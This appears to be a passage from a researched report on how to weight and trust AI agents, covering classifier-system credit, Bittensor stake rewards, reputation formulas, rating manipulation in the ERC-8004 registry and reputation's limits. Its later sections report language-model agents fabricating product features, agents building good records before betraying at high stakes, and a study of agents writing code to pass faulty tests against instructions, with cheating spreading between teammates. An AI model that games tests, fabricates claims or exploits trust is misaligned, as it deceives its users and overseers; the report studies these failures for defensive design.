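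bid = β × specificity × strength

Here β is a constant between 0 and 1, and specificity is the fraction of the input that the rule's condition fixes. The program picks a winner at random, with each rule's chance proportional to its bid. The winner's bid goes to the rule that acted one step earlier, and the winner keeps any outside reward its action earns. This scheme is called the bucket brigade, after the chains of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

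The payments give credit to rules that make a later success possible. Suppose that rule 1 always sets up rule 2, which then earns 100 from outside. Both start with a strength of 100 and bid 10% of their strength in each run. In the first run, rule 2 pays 10 to rule 1 and finishes with 190. In the second, it pays 19, which is more than the 10 rule 1 bids, so rule 1 starts to profit. After 50 runs, rule 1 has about 970 and rule 2 about 995, although rule 1 has never received an outside reward. Both are approaching 1,000, where each rule bids 100 and receives 100. Once credit settles, a rule's bid therefore equals its average payoff, whatever its specificity.

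A rule can have a high average payoff and still be wrong in some situations. Suppose a program faces situations A and B equally often. Going left in A earns 1,000, going right in B earns 100, and any other move earns nothing. The program has three rules: "in A, go left", "in B, go right" and "always go left". The last rule is always wrong in B, but it also earns the reward in some rounds of A. Once credit settles, it averages 200 each time it acts, twice as much as the correct rule for B, so the program makes the wrong move in B two times out of three. The general rule earns more than the correct one whenever the reward in A is more than three times the reward in B.

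Holland's systems also breed new rules from strong ones and tend to delete weak ones, so the correct rule for B may disappear. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* calls rules like "always go left" strong overgenerals and describes them as the "Achilles' heel" of systems that select by strength. *Strength or Accuracy?* traces them to biased reward functions, such as the one in the example, which gives a much larger reward for being right in A than in B. A designer can't always remove the bias by making rewards equal, because it is inherent in all but the simplest multi-step tasks. For instance, an action next to the goal is usually worth more than one far from it.

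A marketplace that pays AI agents by the job could have the same problem. An agent that does well on a few high-paying jobs might earn more credit than a specialist in low-paying ones, and then win low-paying jobs that it does badly.

Part of the error comes from choosing rules in proportion to their credit. If the reward were 100 in both A and B, the general rule would earn only 50 on average, but the program would still pick it in B a third of the time. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems* simulates a simpler case, in which two rules each play a different slot machine, with average payouts of 3 and 1. After 20,000 rounds, the program still picks the better machine only 75% of the time, and the economists Brian Arthur and Carl Simon proved that this share persists in the long run. More experience makes the credit more precise but leaves the proportions the same, as with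 the additive weighting rule described earlier.

### Selecting rules by the accuracy of their predictions

Holland's first working program, CS-1 (1978), had come closer to selecting for accuracy, because it sharply cut the score of any rule that predicted more reward than it received. Bull thinks the later move to average payoff was perhaps the most significant difference between CS-1 and the later design.

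In 1995 Stewart Wilson returned to judging rules by accuracy with a system called XCS. Each rule in XCS predicts the payoff it will receive. Its fitness, which determines whether it survives and breeds, depends only on how accurate those predictions are. The table applies this to the three rules in the example, assuming that each rule predicts its own average payoff.

| Rule | Average payoff when it acts | Average error of its prediction |
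|---|---|---|
| In A, go left | 1,000 | 0 |
| In B, go right | 100 | 0 |
| Always go left | 200 | 320 |

The general rule predicts 200 but gets 1,000 in A and nothing in B, so it is wrong every time. The correct rule for B earns less but predicts its payoff exactly, so XCS keeps it. XCS still uses predicted payoffs to choose its next move. Holland's standard design used one balance to decide both which rule should act now and which rules should survive, and Wilson separated the two decisions.

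A credit scheme for AI agents could similarly ask each agent to predict how well it will do on a task, then score the prediction. But an agent that correctly predicted its own failure would score well, so the operator would also have to use the predictions themselves when assigning work.

Wilson's method also has weaknesses. Pier Luca Lanzi points out that XCS compares a rule's accuracy with that of other rules for the same situation. A rule with no competitors therefore gets high fitness even if it is inaccurate. Bull cites a 2005 result in which ZCS, Wilson's earlier and simpler system that selects by payoff, did better than XCS in some noisy environments. This is probably because even the best action has unpredictable results there, so a good rule's predictions look inaccurate.

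Other researchers kept the payments but changed the auction. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes how Jürgen Schmidhuber let agents set their own bids and required that payments neither create nor destroy credit. Eric Baum's Hayek machine then added strict property rights. The highest bidder buys the right to act from its previous owner, collects any reward its action earns, and sells the right to the next bidder.

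This can remove the general rule from the example. If a specialist always outbids it in A, the general rule wins only in B, where it pays for the right to act and earns nothing, so it eventually goes broke. Without a specialist for A, it could bid just under 500 everywhere and survive on what it earns in A. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention a version in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Its designers proved that a Nash equilibrium of the market, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, produces the best possible policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that real agents will reach this equilibrium.

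### How Bittensor turns stake into rewards

In these systems, the environment supplies the reward, whereas in Bittensor other participants judge the work, and their influence depends on their stake. The network consists of subnets, each a separate marketplace for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or translating text. Miners do the work and validators score it. Anyone who holds the network's token, TAO, can add it to a validator's stake and share in that validator's earnings. *Bittensor Protocol* gives the formulas the network used until February 2025.

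Every 360 blocks (batches of entries in the network's public ledger), the system collects the validators' scores and processes them in four steps.

1. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake were willing to give. This becomes the miner's ceiling.
2. It reduces every score above the ceiling to the ceiling.
3. It multiplies each validator's reduced score by that validator's stake and adds up the results to get the miner's ranking.
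4. It divides 41% of the newly issued tokens among miners in proportion to their rankings.

Another 41% goes to validators and those who lend them stake, and the remaining 18% goes to the subnet's creator. The system calculates a validator's share by multiplying the validator's stake by the score it gave each miner, dividing by the sum of that product over all validators, and smoothing the result over time. This gives the validator a claim on each miner's success, and it can lose part of that claim for scoring a miner above the ceiling.

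In the example below, three validators score two miners, X and Y. The last column assumes the maximum penalty for scores above the ceiling and enough time for the smoothing to settle.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for X | Score for Y | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6% |

Validators with only 40% of the stake support a score of 0.9 for X, so X's ceiling is 0.2. Validator 1 alone has enough stake to set Y's ceiling at 0.8. The rankings are 0.2 for X and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 for Y, so Y receives 72% of the miners' tokens even though two of the three validators think X is much better. A plain stake-weighted average would have given Y 52%.

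The ceiling does stop a minority of the stake from inflating a miner's pay. If validators with 40% of the stake gave top scores to a useless miner and everyone else gave it zero, the miner's ceiling would be zero and it would earn nothing. But a holder of more than half the stake can decide what counts as good work, and is then paid for giving scores that match its own standard. Validator 1 earns 83% of the validators' pay with 60% of the stake, and would earn 74% even without the penalty. If it keeps its earnings in the network, its stake grows further. The formulas don't compare scores with any outside measure of quality.

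### What the Bittensor records show

*Bittensor Protocol* analyses 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have controlled a majority by cooperating. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets.

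The study also measured the correlations between stake, performance and reward within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation | Miners | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Performance and reward | 0.10 to 0.30 | about 0.50 |
| Stake and performance | about 0 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

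Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Stake therefore accounts for 25% to 64% of the variation in miners' rewards, and performance accounts for 1% to 9%.

These figures are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because "performance" here means agreement among validators. For a miner, performance is a trust score reflecting how much validators agree about its work. For a validator, it measures how close its scores are to the stake-weighted median. An accurate validator that disagreed with a mistaken majority would count as a poor performer. A miner that every validator agreed was mediocre could have a high trust score and still deserve low pay.

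The direction of causation is also uncertain. The study concludes that stake drives miners' earnings, but the published formula for a miner's reward uses the validators' stake, not the miner's own. Successful miners may have more stake because they leave their earnings in the network. The study's interpretation is more convincing for validators, because the formula makes their stake a direct cause of their reward.

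The study tested three ways to link miners' pay more closely to their trust scores. Splitting rewards partly by performance raised the correlation between performance and reward by about 0.04 at most, and a 20% bonus raised it by 0.009. Replacing a miner's ranking with its trust score raised the correlation by 0.36 but almost eliminated the link between stake and reward. All three would still reward agreement, so none would necessarily improve the miners' work.

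The records stop just before 13 February 2025, when an upgrade called Dynamic TAO changed how the network divides new tokens among subnets. The 64 largest validators used to decide this division, which now depends on how all holders distribute their stake. According to the study, the upgrade was likely to affect concentration considerably, so the study's numbers may not apply to the current network.

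### Stake caps and split accounts

To make a takeover harder, *Bittensor Protocol* proposes capping each wallet's influence at the 88th percentile of stake, which would give the richest 12% of wallets equal influence. When the study applied this cap to recorded holdings, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. Weighting wallets by the logarithm of their stake, or by a power of it such as the square root, raised that share only two- or threefold.

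The test assumes that holders don't react to the rules. But a cap applies to each wallet, so one person can get around it by splitting tokens across several wallets. The table shows how much influence a holder of 100 tokens would have under different rules.

| How the holder divides 100 tokens | In proportion to stake | Square root of stake | Cap of 5 per wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wallet | 100 | 10 | 5 |
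| Ten wallets of 10 | 100 | 32 | 50 |
| A hundred wallets of 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Splitting a stake across several wallets gains nothing when influence is proportional to stake, but it increases the owner's influence under any rule that gives large wallets less than proportional influence. A designer who can't tell which wallets belong to the same person has to choose between letting the rich dominate and rewarding people for creating false identities. A stake cap therefore works only to the extent that the network can link wallets to their owners.

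False identities also affect systems that use no stake. If an operator weights agents by log score but gives every new account the same starting weight, a party with 90 of the 100 accounts begins with 90% of the influence. Accurate forecasts by the others would gradually reduce that share, but the party could regain it by continuing to open accounts. A party with many accounts that have different records is also more likely to own one that scored well by luck.

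### Ratings and the standing of raters

A common way to turn good and bad ratings into a score is the beta reputation formula:

reputation = α/(α + β)

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) calculates an agent's reputation as α/(α + β), with α and β both starting at 1. A good result adds 1 to α, and a bad one adds 1 to β (unrelated to Holland's constant). A new agent therefore starts at 0.5. Nine good results and one bad one give it 10/12, or 0.83, while 90 good and 10 bad give it 91/102, or 0.89.

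Like the imaginary calls in the earlier method of shrinking scores, the two starting units move scores from short records towards 0.5, but only slightly. An agent with ten good results out of ten scores 0.92, which is higher than the score of the agent with 90 out of 100. The formula also gives every result equal weight, so 100 favourable ratings from accounts with the same owner would raise a score to 0.99.

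EigenTrust addresses this by weighting each rating by the rater's own standing. It starts from a few accounts that the operator vouches for. Each account divides its trust among the accounts it has had good experiences with, and the system repeatedly updates everyone's standing:

new standing = (1 − ε) × trust received from others + ε × the operator's initial trust

An account gives another account trust equal to its own standing multiplied by the fraction of its trust that it assigns to that account. The constant ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much the operator's choices count. Google's original method of ranking web pages used a similar calculation.

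Suppose the operator vouches only for Ann, who puts all her trust in Ben. Ben gives 90% of his trust to Ann and, by mistake, 10% to one of a group of fake accounts that trust only one another. If ε is 0.2, the standings settle at 47% for Ann, 38% for Ben and 15% for the whole group. The group's total stays at 15% whether it has two members or 2,000, because it depends on how much trust Ben gives the group. If Ben corrected his mistake, the group's total would fall to zero. But if the operator split its initial trust equally among all accounts, the group could gain standing by adding members.

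Johnson combines beta reputation and EigenTrust in a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. An agent's voting weight is a mixture of its two scores, with upper and lower limits. Newcomers get the minimum weight and can't review others' contributions until they have a track record.

Agents in this protocol gain reputation when the group accepts their contributions and when their votes match the final decision. As on Bittensor, reputation measures agreement, and a correct dissenter loses reputation when the majority is wrong. The risk is greater when many voters are copies of one model. Johnson acknowledges that such copies don't give independent judgements and that the protocol has no firm rule to ensure diversity.

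In Johnson's simulations of 100 agents of seven behavioural types, the protocol still did better than a simple majority vote. Under moderate adversity, its precision (the share of accepted items that were right to accept) was 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for majority voting. Under stress, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Reputation weighting contributed 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under stress. Hiding votes until everyone had committed to one contributed over eight points in both conditions. It probably also made reputation a better guide to judgement, since agreement is better evidence of judgement when voters can't copy one another. The simulation results depend on how Johnson programmed the agents.

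### Ratings in an open registry

Anyone can rate AI agents in the ERC-8004 registry, a public standard for recording agents' identities and feedback about them on blockchains, the shared ledgers used for cryptocurrencies. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 to let agents decide whether to deal with strangers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected its records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. By then the registry had more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records.

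| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

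Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from the same source, directly or through other wallets. A shared source suggests common ownership but does not prove it. A service that sets up wallets for many customers could make unrelated people look coordinated, so the percentages may be too high. To reduce this problem, they excluded automated contracts as funding sources. They also found that the largest groups reviewed many agents one after another, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated posting than independent reviewing.

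Among agents that had both flagged and other feedback, the flagged records raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Coordinated feedback therefore did not always inflate scores, and some of it may have been an attempt to fill an empty registry with data. Whatever its purpose, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no independent reputation.

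Feedback was already highly concentrated at the start. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that one address submitted 645 of the 980 feedback records about the first 10,000 agents. Liu doesn't treat this as proof of bad intent. Only 72 of those agents had a description Liu could retrieve and read, so some ratings may concern agents that do little or nothing.

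Manipulating ratings is cheap because a reviewer pays only the transaction fee. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only addresses, not who controls them. Most agents also have few ratings, so on each blockchain one more top rating is enough to lift the median agent's average to 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents would need five or fewer to reach that score. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times the median cost of changing its score. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether false ratings had caused anyone to lose money.

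Even honest ratings in the registry can be hard to combine. Reviewers can attach any label and almost any number, so an average can mix scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. On Base, 764 records have values above 100, and 730 of these report revenue. An agent could have a high average because it earns a lot, regardless of how well it works.

The standard's specification already warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to false identities, and it leaves users and outside services to choose which reviewers to count. The findings therefore count most against treating the raw average as a measure of trust. But filtering requires some way to tell which reviewers are reliable, and Xiong and colleagues report that the reviewer-rating services envisaged in the specification don't yet exist.

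### Making influence harder to manufacture

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a completed task that others can verify. This would be a large change because at least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain contain no evidence of either. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that the most common agent payment system uses. Proof of payment wouldn't be enough, because an owner who controls both the reviewer and the agent keeps the money and loses only the fee. Xiong and colleagues also suggest weighting reviews by the amount paid, or requiring a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the review to be false. A deposit works only if someone can settle the dispute correctly.

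The registry could reduce the effect of extreme values by fixing a range for each kind of rating, using medians instead of averages, and limiting how many ratings from one reviewer count. The limit matters because one reviewer on Base posted 1,181 records about a single agent. A median resists a few extreme ratings but not a majority of false ones, which someone could afford to post when each rating costs a fraction of a cent.

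Xiong and colleagues therefore want limits to apply to people or organisations, with reviewers grouped by verified identity or common source of funds. This would also address the weakness of the stake cap. Funding records are only a partial solution, because some owners could hide the connection and some unrelated users would share a limit. Stronger identity checks would reduce both errors but make the registry less open.

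*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits losses without identifying the false accounts. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in money, to other agents it knows. A buyer can pay a stranger only if chains of this trust connect them and have enough unused capacity to cover the payment. The payment reserves that capacity. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback permanently removes it.

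Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a dishonest group through two links, each worth 10. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group must use one of these links, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time. The group can add thousands of accounts and declare unlimited trust among them without raising that figure. The same principle held the false identities to 15% in the EigenTrust example, but here it limits an amount of money.

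An attacker could also pose as a buyer and leave false complaints to use up the trust between honest agents. AgentValve reduces this damage by letting a dishonest buyer gain capacity only after paying honest sellers, and by limiting how many links a payment can cross. With a limit of four links, for example, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers lets it destroy at most three dollars of capacity.

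The researchers tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on artificial data. With up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the calculated limit. Approving an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is a lot for agents that typically earn 70 cents in total on Base. The guarantee also depends on a set of honest starting accounts and on honest buyers reporting bad service before a deadline.

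AgentValve caps how much buyers can lose but doesn't measure how good a seller's work is. A seller that earns honest buyers' trust by serving them well can still cheat them, up to the limit the buyers have set.

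## Why a good record does not establish trustworthiness

Suppose that an operator has solved the problems described so far, and each agent's weight reflects exactly how accurate it has been. The operator now wants to rely on the agents with the most weight for a new task. Past accuracy supports that decision only if four further premises hold:

1. The agent that takes the new task is the same agent that earned the record.
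2. The new task resembles the old ones.
3. The agent's motives stay the same when more is at stake.
4. Agents fail independently, so several good records together are worth more than one.

With a human expert, the first premise is rarely in doubt. With AI agents, there are reasons to doubt all four.

### Whether the agent is still the same

A language-model agent combines a model with instructions, tools and a memory, and its owner can replace any of these while keeping the agent's name. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that this makes reputation unworkable for such agents. They list eight conditions that reputation depends on. The rated party has to persist over time, behave consistently, deal with the same community repeatedly and remember what happened. Others have to be able to observe its conduct and learn from seeing it punished. A bad reputation has to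 hurt the party that has it, and a new identity has to be hard to get. They trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to copy.

Language-model agents meet few of these conditions. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it learns nothing lasting from a bad rating. An owner can also replace a badly rated agent with an identical copy in seconds. The ERC-8004 registry attaches reputation to a wallet address, so the record remains even if the owner replaces all the software behind that address.

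A record is also slow to reflect such a change. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of 500 tasks, and its owner then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds on 70%. After 50 more tasks, the agent's overall success rate has fallen only to 92.7%.

One reply is to attach the record to the exact version of the agent instead of its name. An owner could supply cryptographic proof (attestation) of which model, instructions and tools the agent is running, and any change would reset its reputation. Hu and colleagues favour attestation, together with real-time monitoring, but they admit that nobody has settled how detailed it should be. An agent's memory changes with every conversation, so resetting after each change would leave no record, but ignoring memory would leave out something that can alter the agent's conduct. An operator could compromise by discounting old results. If each of the 500 earlier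 results counted a fifth as much as a new one, the agent in the example would stand at 86.7% after its 50 tasks with the cheaper model.

People also use reputation to deter misconduct, which requires that someone, such as the owner, loses when the agent misbehaves. Corporations have no bodies either, but Hu and colleagues accept that corporate reputation works because shareholders lose money and executives face prosecution. They also accept that holding owners responsible works for today's commercial AI services, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents through long chains and some agents run with no owner at all. This forecast counts less against reputation systems in which every agent has a known owner. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib to keep agents tied to owners through "algorithmic corporations" that humans own, AIs run and courts can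 hold liable.

A third option is a bond, a deposit that the owner forfeits if the agent cheats. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make false identities uneconomic, but they object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. An operator who only wants reliable work has little reason to mind. In practice, though, a bond deters only cheating that gains less than the deposit, and someone has to establish who was at fault.

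Some evidence also suggests that penalties can change an agent's own behaviour. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models made up product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. The researchers then lowered a merchant's rating, and so its sales, when buyers complained. After each drop, they sent the merchant a short note asking it to reconsider what might have caused the loss. All the models they tested then fabricated much less. Merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they did, and so never received the note, kept fabricating.

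This partly answers Hu and colleagues, because a model with fixed weights did respond to a penalty. But the response depended on the added note. Stating the reputation rule in the instructions didn't produce the same self-correcting reasoning. An owner who removes the note or clears the memory of past losses may also remove the restraint.

Hu and colleagues' argument is strongest against treating the agent itself as the party that reputation rewards and punishes, and weaker against a record that belongs to a verified version of the agent and an owner with something to lose. They acknowledge that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of language-model agents, worked, and note that its agents had persistent identities and stable configurations.

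### When the task or the stakes change

An agent that has not changed can still do badly on a new kind of task. In the MiniRep study, Zhang and colleagues ranked seven models on competition mathematics, Python programming and labelling the emotions in short texts. Kimi and MiniMax came first and second in mathematics but second-last and last in both other subjects. An operator who used the mathematics rankings to weight the models on programming tasks would have given the most weight to the two weakest. Each ranking rests on only 100 tasks, but chance alone is unlikely to have moved the same two models from the top to the bottom in both other subjects.

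Keeping a separate record for each type of task avoids this mistake but makes each record shorter. An agent with 600 results spread evenly over six types has only 100 for each type, too few to show a modest difference in skill, according to the earlier calculations.

Separate records don't show how an agent will behave when the stakes are higher. Suppose one agent is honest and another is honest only while cheating would gain it less than $500. If every task so far was worth $10, both have the same record, and more $10 tasks won't tell them apart. An agent can also build such a record quickly. Hu and colleagues point out that software can complete many small transactions in a few hours and then use the resulting reputation in one large one.

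The merchants in Yang and colleagues' experiment are a milder version of this second agent. They were more honest when lying reduced their sales, so a good record from a closely monitored market would be weak evidence of how they would behave without monitoring.

A good reputation can weaken monitoring. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. In their model of buyers, with the settings they use, a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest rating as about one with the highest. They leave measuring this ratio to future work. To compensate for the missing complaints, they penalise the same level of complaints more heavily when the seller's rating is higher.

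Suppose an agent expects to earn 100 credits from future work and will lose them all if caught cheating. With a 50% chance of being caught, it gains on average from cheating only when the proceeds exceed 50 credits. If a good reputation cuts the chance of detection by a factor of 4.6, to about 11%, the proceeds need only exceed about 11 credits. But a trusted agent usually has more future income to lose, which discourages cheating. Which effect is larger depends on how much extra work a good rating brings and how much scrutiny it removes.

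### One late failure against a long record

Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks well and then betrays its user on the next one. Under the beta formula described earlier, its reputation falls from 0.995 (201/202) to 0.990 (201/203). If the first 200 tasks were worth $1 each and the last was worth $1,000, the agent has done far more harm than good and still has a nearly perfect score.

Faster forgetting makes the score react more. A common method is

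new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × latest result

where a result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a larger a means faster forgetting. One of the simple systems that Zhang and colleagues tested uses an a of 0.15. The table starts from an agent with a long perfect record. Its last column gives the price of forgetting, which is the approximate chance that an honest agent with a true success rate of 80% has a higher score than an honest agent with a rate of 90%.

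| Weight on the latest result | Score after one failure | Failures in a row before the score drops below 0.9 | Chance that the 80% agent outranks the 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all results (beta, 200 tasks) | 0.99 | 22 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 6 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 3 | 11% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 1 | 24% |

When a is 0.15, the score carries about as much information as an average of the last 12 results. A single honest mistake then looks the same as a betrayal, and the operator ranks the two honest agents in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

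A score that discounts old outcomes quickly also recovers quickly after an agent cheats. An agent that cheats on every twentieth task has a lifetime success rate of 95%, but with a at 0.15, its score recovers to 0.99 before each time it cheats. If it can choose which task in each twenty to cheat on, it will presumably choose the most valuable.

An operator can instead lower scores quickly and raise them slowly. MiniRep does this in its record of recent quality, giving a weight of 30% to a result below the current score and 8% to one above it. One complete failure would cut a perfect score to 0.70, and the agent would need 22 perfect results to get back above 0.95, compared with 7 under the 15% rule. This also lowers the scores of honest agents whose results vary. If every result were a pass or a fail, an agent that passes 90% of the time would have an average score of only 0.71.

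All these rules act after the failure. None of them prevents the first betrayal, because until then the agent's record is perfect.

### Checking the answer as well as the record

MiniRep tries to catch the first betrayal by examining each answer before deciding how much weight to give it. It estimates an answer's quality from how well it agrees with the other answers and from the judgement of a small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise correct ones. A second model looks for signs of manipulation. An agent's weight is then roughly

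weight from its record × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

If MiniRep blocks an answer as suspicious, it sets the risk to at least 0.9 and divides the answer's weight by a further 100. An answer of median quality then keeps less than one hundred-thousandth of the weight its author's record would have given it, so even an excellent reputation can't offset the penalty.

The other main idea is to limit the combined weight of agents that share a model. For m copies, the limit is the weight of the strongest copy multiplied by 1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1). Three equal copies therefore count as at most 1.11 agents, and ten count as at most 1.32.

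Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on 100 tasks in each of the three subjects. Every team had ten agents, up to three of them malicious. The attacks included submitting coordinated wrong answers, slightly altering correct ones, and behaving well for 30 tasks before starting to attack. Each subject had 112 attack conditions, which combined seven attacks, four mixtures of strong and weak models, and four choices of which agents were malicious. The seven baselines were an equal vote of all ten agents, an equal vote of seven chosen at random, a single smoothed score, beta reputation, EigenTrust, the TrueSkill rating system from online games, and a composite score called Babylon. The table gives average scores in per cent.

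| Task | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Python programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep was clearly ahead only in mathematics, where it beat every baseline in 84 of the 112 conditions. Without an attack, it did worse than an equal vote in programming and on partial credit for emotion labels.

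Even in mathematics, MiniRep seems to do well mainly because it is better at recognising good answers, whoever wrote them, and less because it resists attacks. Adding attackers lowered its score by 4.80 points, but lowered the score of beta reputation, the best baseline under attack, by only 0.88. MiniRep's lead over beta reputation therefore fell from 11.5 points to 7.6.

The late betrayals are the most relevant test here. Zhang and colleagues report eight such cases in programming, all with a team of seven strong and three weak agents. MiniRep beat the best baseline by one to three points in five cases, tied in two and lost in one. They report no significance tests, and with 100 tasks per case, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

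The experiments also favoured MiniRep in some ways. Its checking models had trained on examples of five of the seven attacks, and it could flag up to 30% of agents as suspicious, which matched the largest share that was malicious. Every method combined the same stored first answers, which made the comparison fair, but the agents didn't debate, so the experiments left out any influence that malicious agents might have had on the others.

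Checking an agent's answers lets the operator rely less on its record, but the operator still has to rely on reputation for work that the checker cannot judge, such as long-term advice.

Identifying a bad agent may not be enough either. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate a series of deals, each of which needed four votes to pass. One agent secretly wanted no deal. The others scored one another's trustworthiness after each negotiation, and within a few negotiations they had identified the saboteur. But the scores raised the agreement rate, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents received explicit guidance on how to use them.

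### Why ten copies are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten agents, each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, all give the same answer. If they make mistakes independently, each one multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so together they multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If they are identical copies that always agree, the ten of them multiply the odds by only 4. Each agent's record correctly shows 80% accuracy in both cases, so the operator cannot tell which case applies from any score that rates agents one at a time.

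Real copies fall between these extremes because they sample their answers with some randomness. If the errors of N equally good agents have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the prediction-market experiment described earlier, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B provided as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters. By this formula, their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. The value of the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a million such copies would be worth less than 1.5 independent forecasters.

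Copies of one model can also take most of the weight. If four equally accurate models take part and one runs as ten copies, those copies hold ten of the 13 equal shares, or 77% of the weight. MiniRep's limit would reduce that to 31%, but applying it requires knowing which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies this information. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so agents with different names and owners may still run on the same model or closely related ones.

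An operator without this information can compare mistakes instead. If two agents each get 20 out of 100 tasks wrong, independent ones should fail on about four of the same tasks, while near-copies will share most of their 20. This test also shows when different tools or data have made copies more independent. But it measures only past failures, and agents that used to fail separately can start failing together once they see one another's work.

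### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of agents starting to fail together. In 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

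Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These rates make a good individual record much weaker evidence that a group will behave well. If ten agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, the chance that at least half of them cheat on a given task is about one in 3,000, but the chance that at least one cheats is 52%. If the system accepts the cheating agent's work and the other nine then see it, most of them will probably cheat too. At least half the group could then cheat on about half of all tasks, rather than on one in 3,000.

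Rejecting cheats only partly kept other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one also cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label may work as permission, and that the code also shows other agents a method that passes. The second possibility would explain why agents copied cheats they knew the reviewer had rejected.

The effect also carried over to a second problem, where the shared record was empty. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). The model hadn't changed, so the tendency to cheat seems to have been in the conversation, where an attested version number would not have revealed it.

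In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread.

Models differed greatly in how often they cheated. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated without seeing an accepted cheat, and 86% did after seeing one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the order of models may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

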